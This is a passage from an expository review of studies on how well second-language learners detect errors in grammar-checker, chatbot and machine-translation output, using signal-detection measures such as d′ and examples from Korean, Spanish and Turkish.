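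An 85% success rate is therefore what one would expect from students who mostly click "accept". The success rate from accepting every flag depends on which flags are counted. In *Errors in Errors*, two native speakers graded 1,136 Grammarly flags and judged 79% of them accurate, or 92% excluding style advice. The gap suggests that learners should be much more suspicious of style advice than of a flagged verb ending.

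Guo and colleagues found a sign that students were judging the feedback. Its accuracy affected how accurately they responded, partly through what they chose to do with each flag. If students had treated all flags alike, accuracy could have had only a direct effect, in which better suggestions produce better sentences. So these students could probably tell good flags from bad ones to some extent, but the 85% figure does not measure how well.

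Unlike Criterion, Grammarly usually supplies the replacement, and this difference may also matter. A supplied replacement makes any suggestion easier to follow, including a wrong one. A student who had to invent a repair for a correct sentence might get stuck, look again and conclude that nothing was wrong with it, whereas a student given a plausible replacement can accept it without getting stuck.

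### Trust and proofreading

Ranalli (2021), in *L2 student engagement with automated feedback on writing* ("L2" means second language), studied this kind of acceptance more closely. Six Mandarin-speaking university students each went through Grammarly's feedback on a text they had written for a current course. Ranalli recorded their screens, then played the recordings back and asked why they had accepted, modified or ignored each suggestion.

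The six students in Ranalli's study treated Grammarly's feedback as proofreading rather than a chance to learn. Ranalli thinks this may be because most suggestions came with a specific correction and so required little work. The students' trust in Grammarly best explained how they used the feedback, though earlier case studies had credited language proficiency. With so few students, this suggests a hypothesis more than it establishes a result, but a class's acceptance rate could rise simply because the students had come to trust Grammarly more.

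Learners know in general that the tool makes mistakes. Ummah and Bisriyah (2022), in *EFL students' perception on Grammarly premium's feedback and dealing with inaccuracies*, surveyed 22 Indonesian students who had used Grammarly's paid version extensively while writing a thesis in English. Twelve said they disagreed with some of its suggestions, but only eight agreed that they had found misleading feedback, while ten were neutral and four disagreed. Yet nearly all of them must have received some. If 88% of flags are right and mistakes occur at random, only about one writer in 600 would get through 50 flags without a bad one, and a thesis normally produces many more than 50. So over half of these students either did not notice the bad flags or did not remember them as misleading. Of the 22 students, 21 said Grammarly's feedback made them more confident in their writing.

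The timing of flags may make judging them harder. In a second experiment, Ranalli and Yamashita recorded 20 second-language students as they wrote essays. They found that 79% of Grammarly's flags appeared on text the student had already moved past. These flags appeared an average of 17.5 seconds after the student finished typing that text, while the students' bursts of typing lasted only 11.6 seconds on average. A writer then has to decide whether to stop and judge the earlier phrase or keep writing. Ranalli and Yamashita suggest that students who turn the checker on only at suitable moments would be better able to identify inaccurate flags, but they did not test this.

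### Why rejecting a chatbot's feedback is not the same as catching its errors

Learners seem much more critical of chatbots. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking the Rejection of L2 Students Toward ChatGPT-Generated Feedback*, report that 45 computer-science students rejected 45.9% of ChatGPT's feedback on their argumentative writing. This high rejection rate doesn't necessarily mean that the students were catching errors.

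*L2 students' barriers in engaging with form and content-focused AI-generated feedback* (Ziqi, Xinhua and colleagues, 2026) describes what seems to be the same group of students in more detail. They attended a university in Macao, and their English was at least B1 (lower intermediate) on the European scale. In 2023 they each wrote a 250-word essay in class on whether AI might replace human workers, then asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, for corrections and advice. They copied each comment into a table and wrote down what they did about it and why. The researchers encouraged them to argue with the chatbot if they disagreed, which may have led them to reject more comments than they would have alone at home.

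| Subject of the comment | Accepted | Argued against | Ignored | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form, such as grammar and word choice | 92 (68%) | 21 (16%) | 22 (16%) | 135 |
| Content, such as arguments and evidence | 130 (59%) | 57 (26%) | 35 (16%) | 222 |

By this count, the students rejected 38% of all the comments and 32% of those on form, though the two papers may have counted rejections differently. Nobody graded the comments, so H and F cannot be calculated.

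The students' reasons are more informative. One student, asked for more detail, replied, "I agree with that, but I can't do so", because the essay would have gone over the word limit. Others refused to act on a comment because it did not identify the faulty sentence. Of the complaints about inconvenience, 63% were about too many suggestions at once and 28% were about repetition. A student who ignores one of many comments on a short essay may not have considered whether it was right.

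Only 11% of the complaints that feedback was useless were about irrelevant comments or mistakes that were not in the essay. These are the complaints in which students came closest to catching a false alarm. When ChatGPT advised one student against technical terms and jargon, the student answered that the essay did not contain any. Another student noticed that ChatGPT had proposed a sentence identical to one already in the essay. Neither objection required much English, since both students could check the feedback against their own text.

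In this category, 67% of the complaints were that ChatGPT had misread what the writer meant. One student had deliberately presented both good and bad effects of technology and rejected a comment that missed this. This fits the view that learners catch the errors that are easier for them to judge, but knowing what they meant to say gives them little help in choosing between "in" and "on".

Students argued against 26% of content comments and 16% of form comments. Ziqi and colleagues connect this difference to the students' background, since they were studying computer science and knew a good deal about the topic. That would fit the same-knowledge view, with students mainly disputing comments they were competent to judge. But GPT-3.5 may also have given better advice on grammar than on arguments, and without graded comments the data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

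Learners' opinions of feedback are also a poor guide to how they act on it. An experiment in *Students' psychological biases towards teacher and AI-generated feedback* gave students the same feedback, labelled as coming from either a teacher or an AI system. Students viewed the feedback less favourably when it carried the AI label, but they made significantly more revisions in response to AI-labelled feedback. The researchers suggest that students may feel less judged by a machine and freer to try things out. Surveys in which learners say they are sceptical of AI feedback therefore cannot show that they reject its mistakes.

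### Language models in the classroom

Chatbots also change what the learner has to judge. According to *Clause Encounters of the Third Kind*, language models tend to reword the learner's sentence immediately, often without explaining the rule or first asking the learner to repair it. Criterion, by contrast, gave users a label to compare with their sentence.

*When Scaffolding Breaks* (Myung, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to avoid this with a chatbot that gives hints and asks questions instead of supplying the answer. The researchers put it into English classes in South Korea for six weeks of writing lessons in 2024, using GPT-4 Turbo in the spring and GPT-4o mini in the autumn. The classes had 157 pupils aged 13 and 14, most of them beginners, and 133 agreed to share their data.

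In the autumn, pupils built 632 English sentences with the chatbot's help. Two to three weeks after the lessons, they wrote on the same topic again without help from AI or the teacher, and repeated 309 of the sentences word for word. Of these, 82.3% were grammatical, so about 55 contained mistakes.

The count of 55 may be too low, because GPT-4o did the grading and may share the tendency of models in the *M-GATE* benchmark to accept ungrammatical sentences. Pupils and the chatbot also wrote the sentences together, so some of the mistakes may have been the pupils' own, which the chatbot failed to correct. Myung and colleagues did not count the wrong suggestions that pupils rejected, so the acceptance rate is unknown. The study does show that errors can remain uncorrected through a whole exchange with a language model, and that pupils can still remember them weeks later.

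Several of the errors began with a reasonable request from the pupil. Korean speakers often leave out the subject of a sentence, and when pupils did this, the model sometimes guessed their meaning wrongly and produced English that was ungrammatical or meant something different. The teacher also required pupils to use a relative pronoun such as "that". One pupil had written "I want to introduce Poeun art hole" and asked for a relative pronoun. The model should have said that the pronoun did not belong there, but it changed the sentence to "I want to introduce a place that is Poeun art hole". The new sentence met the requirement, so the pupil had a reason to be satisfied with it. It still contained "hole", presumably a mistake for "hall".

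Some pupils in a sample of 15 asked the chatbot to confirm that something was right, with questions such as "So I shouldn't use 'the' here?" These questions made up 16% of what the strongest pupils asked. But the same chatbot had helped them write the sentence, so if it had misinterpreted them once, it could easily do so again.

### What the newest accuracy figures leave open

The models in that classroom are now old. The closest figures for how often a current model gives a learner a wrong correction are still Karpo and Chernodub's, but an edit that did not match the human annotators' was not necessarily wrong. To find the true error rate, somebody would have to read each unmatched edit and decide whether it made the sentence worse, left it equally good or improved it, roughly as Lavolette and colleagues did for Criterion's flags.

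Current models may well introduce fewer outright errors than Criterion did, but a learner who accepts all their unnecessary edits may end up with correct English that is no longer their own. *Accurate but Natural?* describes this risk as over-correction, in which the model rewrites more than it needs to and loses the structure of the learner's sentence. It is hard to say whether a learner who accepts such an edit has made a mistake, so studies of language models will need at least three categories, while the Criterion calculation used two.

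The explanations that come with corrections can also be wrong. *Annotating Errors in English Learners' Written Language Production* (2025) describes an automated feedback system that chose from prepared templates. When no template suited the error, the system did not reliably withhold feedback, so a learner could get an explanation that did not fit the sentence. The wrongly named errors in the Criterion study were similar, and students acted on them as readily as on correctly named ones.

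There appears to be no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that planted wrong grammar corrections among right ones from a language model and counted how many of each learners accepted. So the best direct measurement of learners' discrimination still comes from 112 false alarms by Criterion, a program that is over ten years old. Today's models write more fluently than Criterion did and can give reasons for a correction when a learner questions it. Learners might therefore accept more of their mistakes, or they might learn more from questioning them, but we can't tell which from the Criterion figures.

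Such an experiment would be hard to run. If 88% of suggestions are right, a learner has to judge about 170 of them to see 20 wrong ones. Even then, a learner whose true d′ was 0.44 could easily score zero by chance, so researchers would need many learners and could say little about any one of them. If half the suggestions were wrong, each learner would need to judge only 40, but learners would soon notice that the tool was unreliable and reject more of its advice than they would from a checker that is usually right.

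## How often learners miss translation errors, and which kinds

A grammar checker marks parts of a text the learner has already written, whereas a machine translator produces the whole text with nothing marked, so the learner has to decide where to look for errors. However, the learner usually has the original to compare it with.

The most direct experiment on this kind of judgement is Chung's (2024) *Second language processing of errors in Korean-to-English machine-translated output*. Chung had 47 Korean learners of English read Korean sentences, each followed by an English translation, and rate the translation's accuracy on a four-point scale, and timed their reading and answers. The mistranslations came from points where Korean and English differ in syntax, word forms or meaning. Learners found it harder to reject mistranslations than to accept correct translations.

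One likely reason is that learners need a specific objection to reject a translation, so they tend to accept sentences they only half understand. They may still be able to tell good translations from bad ones. A learner who accepts 85% of the good translations and 40% of the bad ones makes far more mistakes on the bad ones, but still distinguishes the two with a d′ of about 1.3. The mistakes are lopsided because c is negative, meaning the learner is generally inclined to accept translations.

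*Processing of Machine Translation Errors by Korean Learners of English* (2024) repeated Chung's task with 25 learners and an eye-tracker. Some translations mishandled a proverb, and others gave a sentence the wrong subject. The less proficient learners looked at the sentences with subject errors more often and kept going back to them, but they still had trouble telling accurate translations from inaccurate ones. They may have sensed that something was odd without being able to decide whether it was wrong.

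### Why seeing the original might not help

Chung also compared two displays, one that showed the Korean and English together and one that showed them one after the other. Seeing the Korean throughout interfered with how learners processed the errors, even though it meant they didn't have to rely on memory.

Chung's earlier paper, *L2 Learners' Use of Raw Machine-Translated Output in Reading Comprehension* (2023), describes this effect as slower reading. Part of it may therefore be harmless, because readers have two sentences to look at instead of one. But the Korean could also make judgement worse in at least two ways.

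A learner who can see both sentences can match them word by word, and a bad literal translation will pass that test. For example, a Korean proverb literally translates as "even monkeys fall from trees", but people use it to mean that everyone makes mistakes. The literal translation has an English counterpart for every Korean word. Once the learner can no longer see the Korean, they mostly remember what it meant and have to judge whether the English means the same thing.

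Learners could also use the Korean to fill in what the English lacks. A learner who has just read about a man who needs help might take "you need help" to be about him, without noticing the pronoun. Reading the Korean should hurt error detection most for proverbs and other literal translations if word-matching is the main problem, and for wrong subjects and missing words if learners are filling in the meaning.

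Layout also affects professionals. *Effects of Translator–Computer Interaction Mode and Educational Levels on Textual Coherence Quality* cites a 2022 experiment by Läubli and colleagues, in which 20 professional translators corrected faulty references between sentences, such as a pronoun that refers to the wrong person. They worked more accurately and efficiently when the text was continuous than when the software split it into segments. A learner who checks one sentence at a time would struggle to catch these errors, however good their English is.

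### What students changed and what they left alone

Shin and Chon (2023), in *Second language learners' post-editing strategies for machine translation errors*, studied a task closer to how learners ordinarily use a translator than rating isolated sentences. Fifty-seven Korean university students wrote an essay about the Internet in Korean, put it through Google Translate, and corrected the English. All were training to be teachers and had upper-intermediate or advanced English. They had practised on some typical translation errors beforehand, and they had half an hour to translate and correct the essay.

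Shin and Chon compared every English sentence with the Korean. They judged 600 of the 931 sentences acceptable and found 360 errors in the other 331. Students left the errors uncorrected in 98 of the faulty sentences (30%) and changed 185 of the acceptable ones (31%). In an average essay of about 16 sentences, the student left roughly two of the six faulty sentences uncorrected and changed three acceptable ones.

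If leaving a sentence alone counts as accepting it, the scores are:

H = 415/600 ≈ 0.69, so z(H) ≈ 0.50

F = 98/331 ≈ 0.30, so z(F) ≈ −0.54

d′ ≈ 0.50 + 0.54 = 1.04

c ≈ −½(0.50 − 0.54) = 0.02

This d′ is much higher than the 0.44 of the students who used Criterion. Given one acceptable sentence and one faulty one, someone with this score would pick out the faulty one about 77% of the time. The students also had no general bias towards accepting the output, perhaps because their task was to correct it. They had other advantages too, since many were strong in English and all knew what each sentence was supposed to mean.

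The score is only a rough measure of the students' judgement. Some students must have rewritten good sentences because they preferred a different wording, which makes their judgement look worse than it was. Others may have reworded a faulty sentence without noticing the error, which makes their judgement look better than it was.

Students missed similar shares of each type of error: 29% of mistranslations, 28% of missing words and 33% of grammatical errors. Surprisingly, they were not much better at spotting mistranslations than grammatical errors, even though they had written the Korean themselves. But many of the mistranslations were close to what the student meant. In one essay, Google Translate described people as immersed in the Internet "without their knowledge", where the writer meant "without realizing".

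When students did change a faulty sentence, they mostly paraphrased it. Of their 327 changes, 257 were paraphrases and only 30 were grammar corrections. Even for grammatical errors, they paraphrased 40 times and corrected the grammar 16 times. A paraphrase can remove an error that the student has not understood, but it can also introduce a new one. One advanced student replaced "fall in love with shopping" with "also addicted with shopping", which is probably closer to the intended meaning but is no longer grammatical.

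Shin and Chon suggest that limited English also explains many of the needless changes. According to Lesznyák's (2026) summary of their argument in *The role of language competence in post-editing performance*, students feel safe with a narrow range of words and structures, and replace correct but less common English with something from that range. For example, one student changed "easy information access" to "an easy access to information", which is slightly worse. The Criterion students also changed a lot of correct text, but a program had told them it was wrong, whereas these students made that judgement themselves.

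The editing improved the translations only slightly. Shin and Chon rated how much of the Korean meaning each sentence conveyed on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average rose from 4.49 to 4.57. Most sentences had little room to improve, but even if the whole gain came from the 331 faulty sentences, those improved by less than a quarter of a point on average, unless the needless edits lowered the scores of other sentences.

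Only the advanced students made a statistically significant improvement, from 4.46 to 4.60. The others went from 4.51 to 4.53. The advanced students left 23% of the faulty sentences uncorrected, compared with 36% for the other group. By a rough calculation from the published averages, they also changed more of the acceptable sentences, 36% compared with 26%. On these figures, the advanced students were hardly better at telling faulty sentences from acceptable ones (a d′ of about 1.1, compared with 1.0), but they were more willing to change the output and seem to have made better repairs.

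Shin and Chon also report that several kinds of edit were associated with lower final scores among the less advanced students, and conclude that these edits had negative effects. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the analysis didn't adjust for each sentence's starting score. Students edited faulty sentences more often than acceptable ones, and the faulty ones had lower scores to begin with.

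### Repairing an error that someone else has found

Showing learners where an error is lets researchers measure correction separately from noticing. *Machine Translation Errors and L2 Learners' Correction Strategies by Error Type* (Yoon and Chon, 2022) did this with 97 South Korean pupils aged 15 and 16. Yoon and Chon ran Korean versions of English textbook passages through Google Translate and picked ten errors from the results, two of each of five types. The pupils saw the Korean text next to the English translation, with the error underlined, and had to correct it without a dictionary.

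| Type of error | Average score |
|---|---|
| Wrong word order | 72% |
| Mistranslated phrase | 71% |
| Mistranslated word | 63% |
| Mistranslated sentence | 53% |
| Wrong verb tense | 44% |

The pupils scored 6 out of 10 on average, but they fully repaired fewer errors than this suggests. The Korean word *mal* can mean "word" or "horse", and Google Translate had written that a soft horse is stronger than a sharp sword. Only 12 pupils changed "horse" to "word". There were only two items of this type, so the average for this type could not have reached 63% unless other pupils got part marks for answers such as "speech" or "language". Two items per type is also too few to show that, for example, tense errors are harder to repair in general.

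Most pupils could not produce the right replacement for "horse", although the error is so absurd that it hardly needs underlining. The error in "Look at this man. Don't you think you need help?" is harder to notice because the English is flawless. The Korean left out the subject, and Google Translate supplied "you" instead of "he". Only 19 pupils corrected it fully, although they had the Korean and the error was underlined. One pupil wrote "him needs", having evidently understood that the sentence was about the man but not how to write it correctly.

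Another sentence used "has been assigned many roles" instead of "was assigned many roles" to describe Leonardo da Vinci in the 1480s. Only 20 pupils corrected it. Understanding the story was little help here. The pupils already knew what had happened and roughly when, but they needed to know which English tense goes with a finished period.

Yoon and Chon also asked the pupils how they had made each correction. On average, pupils said they had guessed from the context for 3.4 of the ten items, translated literally from the Korean for 3.1, and used something they had already learned for 2.1. So they relied mainly on what the text was supposed to mean. This fits the view that learners can judge work they could not have produced, but the low rate of full repairs shows that learners who notice an error often fail to correct it fully.

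### Reading through a translation

Chung's reading study tested the opposite direction, with translations from the learners' second language into their first. Thirty advanced Korean learners of English read excerpts of about 500 words from three English stories. Naver Papago, a translator popular in South Korea, had produced Korean versions with eight to ten errors each. Most were literal translations or awkward expressions, and none were grammar errors. Each learner read one story without a translation, one with the Korean available after the English, and one with the Korean available before it.

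When learners saw the English first, they spent an average of 205 seconds on it and 64 on the Korean. When they saw the Korean first, they spent 80 seconds on it and only 110 on the English. Chung therefore recommends reading the original first and using the translation to check it. The advice is sensible, but the experiment may exaggerate how much the order matters. All the learners got the Korean-first story last, when they may have been tired, and already knowing the plot from the Korean would have let them read the English faster.

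Each story came with five questions, three of them about details that Papago had mistranslated. Learners answered these three correctly 54% of the time without a translation, 57% when the translation came second and 59% when it came first. Guessing would have given about 33%. The differences between conditions were not significant, so there is no sign that Papago's errors misled these learners overall. But each figure is based on only 90 answers, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The translation may also have misled learners about some details while helping them understand others.

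Learners who answered all three detail questions correctly spent 56 seconds on the Korean translation, compared with 82 seconds for those who got only one right. Chung suggests that learners who relied heavily on the translation also accepted its errors. But learners who found the English difficult would have spent longer on the Korean and scored lower anyway.

Of the 28 learners who used the translations, 14 called them inaccurate and only five called them accurate, yet 22 found them helpful. These ratings show only general distrust, and nobody asked the learners to look for particular mistakes. Tomczak-Łukaszewska notes that how much errors stand out can depend on why someone is reading. Chung's learners were reading for the story, while Shin and Chon's were looking for things to fix.

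### Which errors each direction hides

Learners who use a translator to write know what they mean but can't fully judge the grammar and wording of the result. Those who use one to read can judge the grammar and wording of the translation but can't fully check its meaning against the original. Tom does both when he corresponds with his landlord.

Suppose the landlord asks about the key to the cellar. Tom writes "They still have the key", meaning the previous tenants, and his translator returns "Sie haben den Schlüssel noch." The German is correct. Tom has learned that *sie* means "they", and he can look up *Schlüssel* to check that it means a door key. If the translator had chosen *Taste*, a key on a keyboard, he could have caught the error the same way. But *Sie* is also the polite word for "you", normally marked by its capital letter, and here it starts the sentence, where either word would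 be capitalized. The landlord reads the sentence as "You still have the key." Tom can't see this second reading, so it doesn't occur to him to name the previous tenants instead.

Now suppose the landlord writes "Der Techniker kommt am Montag um halb acht." *Halb acht* means 7.30, halfway to eight, but the translator returns "The technician is coming on Monday at half eight", which in British English means 8.30. Tom's perfect English can't help him catch the error, because the sentence is good English and nothing else in the letter mentions the time. If he checks the German, he will recognise *halb* and *acht* as "half" and "eight" and feel surer of the wrong answer. Word-matching may have misled Chung's learners in the same way. A clumsier translation, such as "at half to eight", might have made him look up the phrase.

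The studies can't show which translation direction is harder overall, because they tested different learners and measured different things. Shin and Chon counted changes to sentences, while Chung counted correct answers about stories. A fair comparison would have the same learners judge the same kinds of error in both directions.

### From clumsy errors to fluent ones

Even the older machine translators made more errors of meaning than of grammar. In almost 40,000 words of textbook translation, Yoon and Chon counted 411 mistranslations and 84 grammatical errors. Mistranslations also made up about two thirds of the errors in the essays Shin and Chon studied. Many mistranslations were still easy to notice. Nobody who reads English well would accept the soft horse, or "people who are out of shopping" as Google Translate's phrase for people who waste their money on shopping.

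Machine translation has improved a great deal since then, and the remaining errors are more likely to be fluent. In 2024, Eo, Lim and colleagues warned in *Detecting Critical Errors Considering Cross-Cultural Factors in English-Korean Translation* that systems still risked seriously distorting meaning. They added politeness to the types of error a detector should look for. A translation with the wrong level of politeness can be grammatical and factually correct but still offend the recipient.

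The GPT-4 models used in the South Korean writing classes in 2024 still made errors with omitted subjects. Better models can use more of the surrounding text to identify the missing subject, but if the text doesn't make it clear, any system has to guess or ask. Newer models can also still depart from what a writer meant, as gpt-5-mini did when revising student essays, but that work was entirely in English, so it doesn't show how often current translation systems make errors.

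If a translator made fewer but more fluent errors, learners would miss a larger share of them but could still end up with better texts. In the essays Shin and Chon studied, 331 of 931 sentences were faulty and students missed 30% of these, so about one sentence in ten stayed wrong. Suppose a newer translator got only 50 of the 931 wrong, but so fluently that students missed 70% of them. Then 35 sentences would stay wrong, fewer than one in 25. For a student who wants a decent essay, this is an improvement. Someone reading a contract or a doctor's instructions has more reason to worry, because the remaining errors could change what they do, and no odd wording would prompt them to check.

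Smoother translations should hurt readers more than writers. Tom was never good at noticing clumsy German, so he loses little when his translator stops producing it. But when he reads a German letter in English translation, awkward English is his best warning of an error, and a smoother translation removes it.

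## Whether knowing the language predicts catching the error

In the museum experiment by Xiao and colleagues, visitors who knew some Spanish noticed awkward English in the translations, but visitors who knew none apparently did not. Visitors who knew Spanish well also noticed translations that read well but got the meaning wrong, which neither of the other groups reliably did.

### The museum experiment

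The visitors had to help a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps through the museum and find something she had lost. In each of four rounds, they read a Spanish message about a place she had been, with an English translation. They rated the translation as correct, unclear or problematic, chose which of two pictures showed the place, and rated their confidence in that choice from 1 to 5. They then learned whether they had chosen the right picture.

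The translations in the first and last rounds were correct, and the two in between were wrong. Each visitor saw only one of three kinds of error.

| Kind of error | Message and its meaning | Translation shown | Picture it suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency error | *Toqué los parlantes blancos que colgaban del árbol* (I touched white loudspeakers that hung from the tree) | "I touched the white speakers hanging from the aol." | The right one |
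| Harmless adequacy error | *Subí al tercer piso* (I went up to the third floor) | "Take it to the third floor." | The right one |
| Misleading adequacy error | *Vi una historia cobrar vida* (I saw a story come to life) | "I saw history come to life." | The wrong one |

Whether an adequacy error was misleading depended on the pictures. For example, both conditions used "There were several girls in glasses" as a bad translation of *Había varias pantallas chicas*, "There were several small screens". In the harmless version, the right picture showed screens with women in glasses on them, so the translation still led to it. In the misleading version, the right picture showed only screens, and the wrong one showed an audience watching a girl in glasses. The choice of picture is therefore little evidence of whether a participant caught the error, unless the error was misleading.

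Visitors rated their own Spanish. The 36 with high proficiency gave all three kinds of faulty translation lower ratings than correct ones. The 353 with some Spanish gave lower ratings only to translations with fluency errors, and the 63 with none didn't rate any kind lower. Ratings also rose with proficiency, probably because knowing Spanish made people more willing to accept correct translations as well as to reject faulty ones.

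The result for visitors with no Spanish is strange, because English speakers who checked the materials beforehand could see the fluency errors, such as the non-word "Aol", from the English alone. The rating question may partly explain this. Someone who can't read the original can honestly answer "unclear" for any translation, so a visitor could notice the odd word and still give the same rating as for a perfect sentence.

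The group was also small. If the researchers divided it evenly, about 21 people saw each kind of error, and each person saw it twice. By a rough calculation, these visitors could have accepted fluency errors 20 percentage points less often than correct translations without the difference reaching statistical significance, so the result doesn't show that people without Spanish are unable to recognize bad English.

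Visitors with some Spanish failed to notice adequacy errors, and this is better evidence because about 118 of them saw each kind. But there were only four messages per kind, and one of the harmless errors was hardly an error, since "I listened to the babbles of a little baby" omits only that the baby in the Spanish is a girl.

Misleading errors also led visitors with no Spanish or some Spanish to choose the right picture less often than they did with correct translations. In the study's model, the main effect of a misleading error cut the odds of a right choice to about a ninth. Someone who would otherwise choose correctly 90% of the time would then do so about 50% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. Visitors with high proficiency showed no significant drop, but only about 12 of them saw misleading errors, so the experiment could have missed a moderate drop.

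### Why visitors followed bad translations

Xiao and colleagues conclude that people who did not know Spanish relied on bad translations because they could not assess them, not because they were confident. Visitors who knew less Spanish were less confident in their choices, which supports this conclusion.

But each step up in proficiency multiplied the odds of a higher confidence rating by only about 1.25. Accuracy fell significantly when the translation was misleading, but confidence didn't. So visitors seem to have felt about as sure when they were wrong as when they were right, which looks more like overconfidence than the researchers' reading suggests.

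But the visitors were rating their confidence in their choice of picture, not in the translation. Someone who read "I saw history come to life" could be certain that a screen showing a historical speech fitted the sentence better than an open book did, and have no opinion on whether the translation was accurate. The ratings therefore don't establish how much people trusted the translation.

It was also reasonable for visitors to follow the translation, because they had to choose a picture and, without Spanish, had little else to go on. Outside a museum they could have asked somebody or put off the decision. Visitors who readily accept whatever the translator produces will have a strongly negative c, but they may accept it as much because they have no alternative as because they trust it.

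At the end, visitors reported assessing the translations by intuition or no particular method, by comparing the Spanish with the English, or by using their knowledge of Spanish. Those who had seen misleading errors were more likely to report comparing the two texts. So some people found a method after losing points, but they lacked the knowledge to make it work. This fits the same-knowledge view better than the idea that users only need a better strategy.

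This isn't a fair test of comparing the texts, however, because visitors first learned that they had gone wrong after the second round, and the fourth translation was correct. Comparing the texts in response could only have helped them in the third round. It might have worked for some messages. In one, the translator turned *auditorio* into "classroom", and even someone with no Spanish could see that *auditorio* looks more like "auditorium".

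The errors also affected how willing visitors were to use the translator again. On a five-point scale, average willingness was 3.00 after harmless adequacy errors, 2.90 after misleading ones and 2.81 after fluency errors. People seem to lose trust over errors that they can see or that cause them problems, and to forgive the rest. The differences in willingness are small, and visitors' Spanish had no significant effect on them.

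### A gradual rise or a threshold?

The museum results look like two thresholds, with some Spanish enough to notice bad wording and much more needed to notice a fluent mistranslation. But three self-rating categories are too coarse to distinguish a threshold from a gradual rise. "Some Spanish" covered 78% of the visitors and could mean anything from a few words remembered from school to comfortable conversation. Detection might rise steadily within that group, even if the group's average was too low to show it.

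Self-ratings are also an imprecise measure of competence, because people apply different standards to themselves. The weakest students in Kruger and Dunning's grammar test thought they were above average. If some visitors overrated their Spanish in the same way, the "some" group would include people who knew almost none, and its detection rate would be lower than that of people with real intermediate Spanish.

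Yoon and Chon used a 30-point English test instead. They sorted 94 of the South Korean pupils who had corrected underlined errors into three groups, with average test scores of 19.7, 26.2 and 28.3.

| Type of error | Low proficiency | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistranslated word | 54% | 64% | 75% |
| Mistranslated phrase | 62% | 76% | 79% |
| Mistranslated sentence | 35% | 56% | 75% |
| Wrong word order | 57% | 76% | 90% |
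| Wrong verb tense | 41% | 38% | 55% |

Scores on most error types rose from group to group. Scores on verb tense stayed flat and then rose, as one would expect if only the best pupils had learned the rule. But there were only two tense items, and the groups did not differ significantly on them.

The apparent shape of the rise also depends on how one measures proficiency. For mistranslated sentences, the gain was about 20 percentage points from the low group to the middle and again from the middle to the high. The rise looks like a straight line when plotted by group, but its second step is nearly three times as steep when plotted against English test scores, because the first step covers 6.4 points on the test and the second only 2.1. The test was probably too easy for the best pupils, who averaged 28.3 out of 30, which would exaggerate the steepness at the top.

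Yoon and Chon nevertheless suggest that only learners above a proficiency threshold can detect and correct a machine translator's errors. Their own experiment can't support this, because the errors were already underlined for the learners. They also cite a 2005 experiment by Kliffer in which university students corrected machine translations from French into English. The weak students had 118 errors, the average ones 53 and the strong ones 12. The difference is large, but Yoon and Chon don't say how many students were in each group.

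The eye-tracking study, *Processing of Machine Translation Errors by Korean Learners of English*, comes closer to measuring detection. Its more proficient readers separated accurate from inaccurate translations more clearly and were better at recognising errors in proverbs and sentence subjects. Such errors can leave the English grammatical. However, the study had only 25 learners, and comparing two groups can show that detection improves with proficiency but not whether it improves gradually. The groups may also have read differently, since Chung found that high- and low-proficiency readers attend to different aspects of the language.

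Not every comparison shows a clear advantage for more proficient students. In the essays that Shin and Chon studied, the advanced students were hardly better than the others at telling faulty sentences from acceptable ones, though they made better repairs. All the students had at least upper-intermediate English, so the range may have been too narrow to reveal much. The result is still a reason to be cautious about studies that count only corrections. Yoon and Chon mention earlier work by Chung in which the number of corrections increased with proficiency, but a student can also make more changes by rewriting more sentences that were already right.

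Which kind of error takes the most language knowledge to catch depends on the direction of translation. In one study, English-speaking trainee translators who were learning Chinese corrected machine translations from English into Chinese. They did best on errors of meaning and worst on errors of fluency. The museum visitors with some Spanish, who read translations into English, showed the opposite pattern. Across 122 errors, the advanced learners of Chinese did better than the intermediate ones, especially on vocabulary.

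Both descriptions of the rise may be right. Catching an error often takes knowledge that a person either has or lacks, such as the fact that *chicas* can mean "small". Each such error has its own threshold, but the share of errors people catch rises gradually as they learn more. They should start catching errors that depend on common words early, and those that depend on rarer meanings or subtle grammar much later.

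### Fluent bilinguals and a Turkish suffix

If catching an error depends on specific facts like these, even people who speak both languages well should miss some. In *Machine translation*, Tosun (2024) tested this with 36 women who spoke Turkish and English.

Turkish verbs in the past tense show how the speaker knows about an event. *Suna eski kocasını affetti* means that Suna forgave her ex-husband, and the ending *-ti* presents this as something the speaker witnessed. *Affetmiş* has the same basic meaning but marks the event as something the speaker heard about or inferred. English has no such ending, but a speaker can add a word like "apparently".

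Each woman judged 80 translations, half in each direction. She could see the original and had no time limit. Tosun had altered Google Translate output so that half of the translations misrepresented the source of the information, for instance by adding "apparently" to a sentence about a witnessed event or leaving it out of one about a reported event.

The score was H − F, the share of correct translations that a woman accepted minus the share of wrong ones. To see what it measures, suppose that someone knows what they need for a share k of the sentences and judges those correctly. Of the rest, they accept a share g, whether the translations are right or wrong. Then:

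H = k + (1 − k)g

F = (1 − k)g

H − F = k

So the score is the share of sentences on which the person has and uses the relevant knowledge, and their general readiness to accept translations cancels out. This is cruder than d′, since it assumes people either know or guess, but it suits a test of a single rule.

The average score was only 0.32. It differed greatly between the 15 women who learned English after age 12 and the 21 who learned it earlier, most of whom grew up speaking Turkish at home and English elsewhere.

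| Translation | Learned English later | Learned English early |
|---|---|---|
| Witnessed event, Turkish to English | 0.95 | 0.46 |
| Witnessed event, English to Turkish | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Reported event, Turkish to English | −0.22 | 0.00 |
| Reported event, English to Turkish | 0.40 | 0.24 |

The later learners' scores of 0.95 and −0.22 could both come from a preference for plain English. A woman who ignored the Turkish ending and rejected every English sentence with an added "apparently" would score 1 on witnessed events and −1 on reported ones. Averaging the two scores cancels this preference and leaves about 0.37 for the later learners and 0.23 for the early ones. For translations into Turkish, the averages are about 0.48 and 0.21. The later learners noticed the distinction more often, but their averages were still well below a perfect score of 1.

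The later learners rated their Turkish at 7 out of 7 and their English at 6, while the early learners rated their Turkish at 5 and their English at 7. So the group with the better Turkish did better, which makes sense when the error depends on a Turkish ending. But the later learners were also much older, at 33 on average compared with about 18, and Tosun acknowledges that the study can't separate the effects of age, proficiency and when they learned English. Trust in machine translation probably doesn't explain the gap, since both groups reported similar levels of it.

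The low scores also reflect a strict definition of error. English speakers don't have to say how they know something, so many translators would accept "Suna forgave her ex-husband" for either Turkish sentence. Some of the women may have noticed the missing "apparently" and decided that it didn't matter, though it might matter a great deal in a witness statement.

### When a little knowledge misleads

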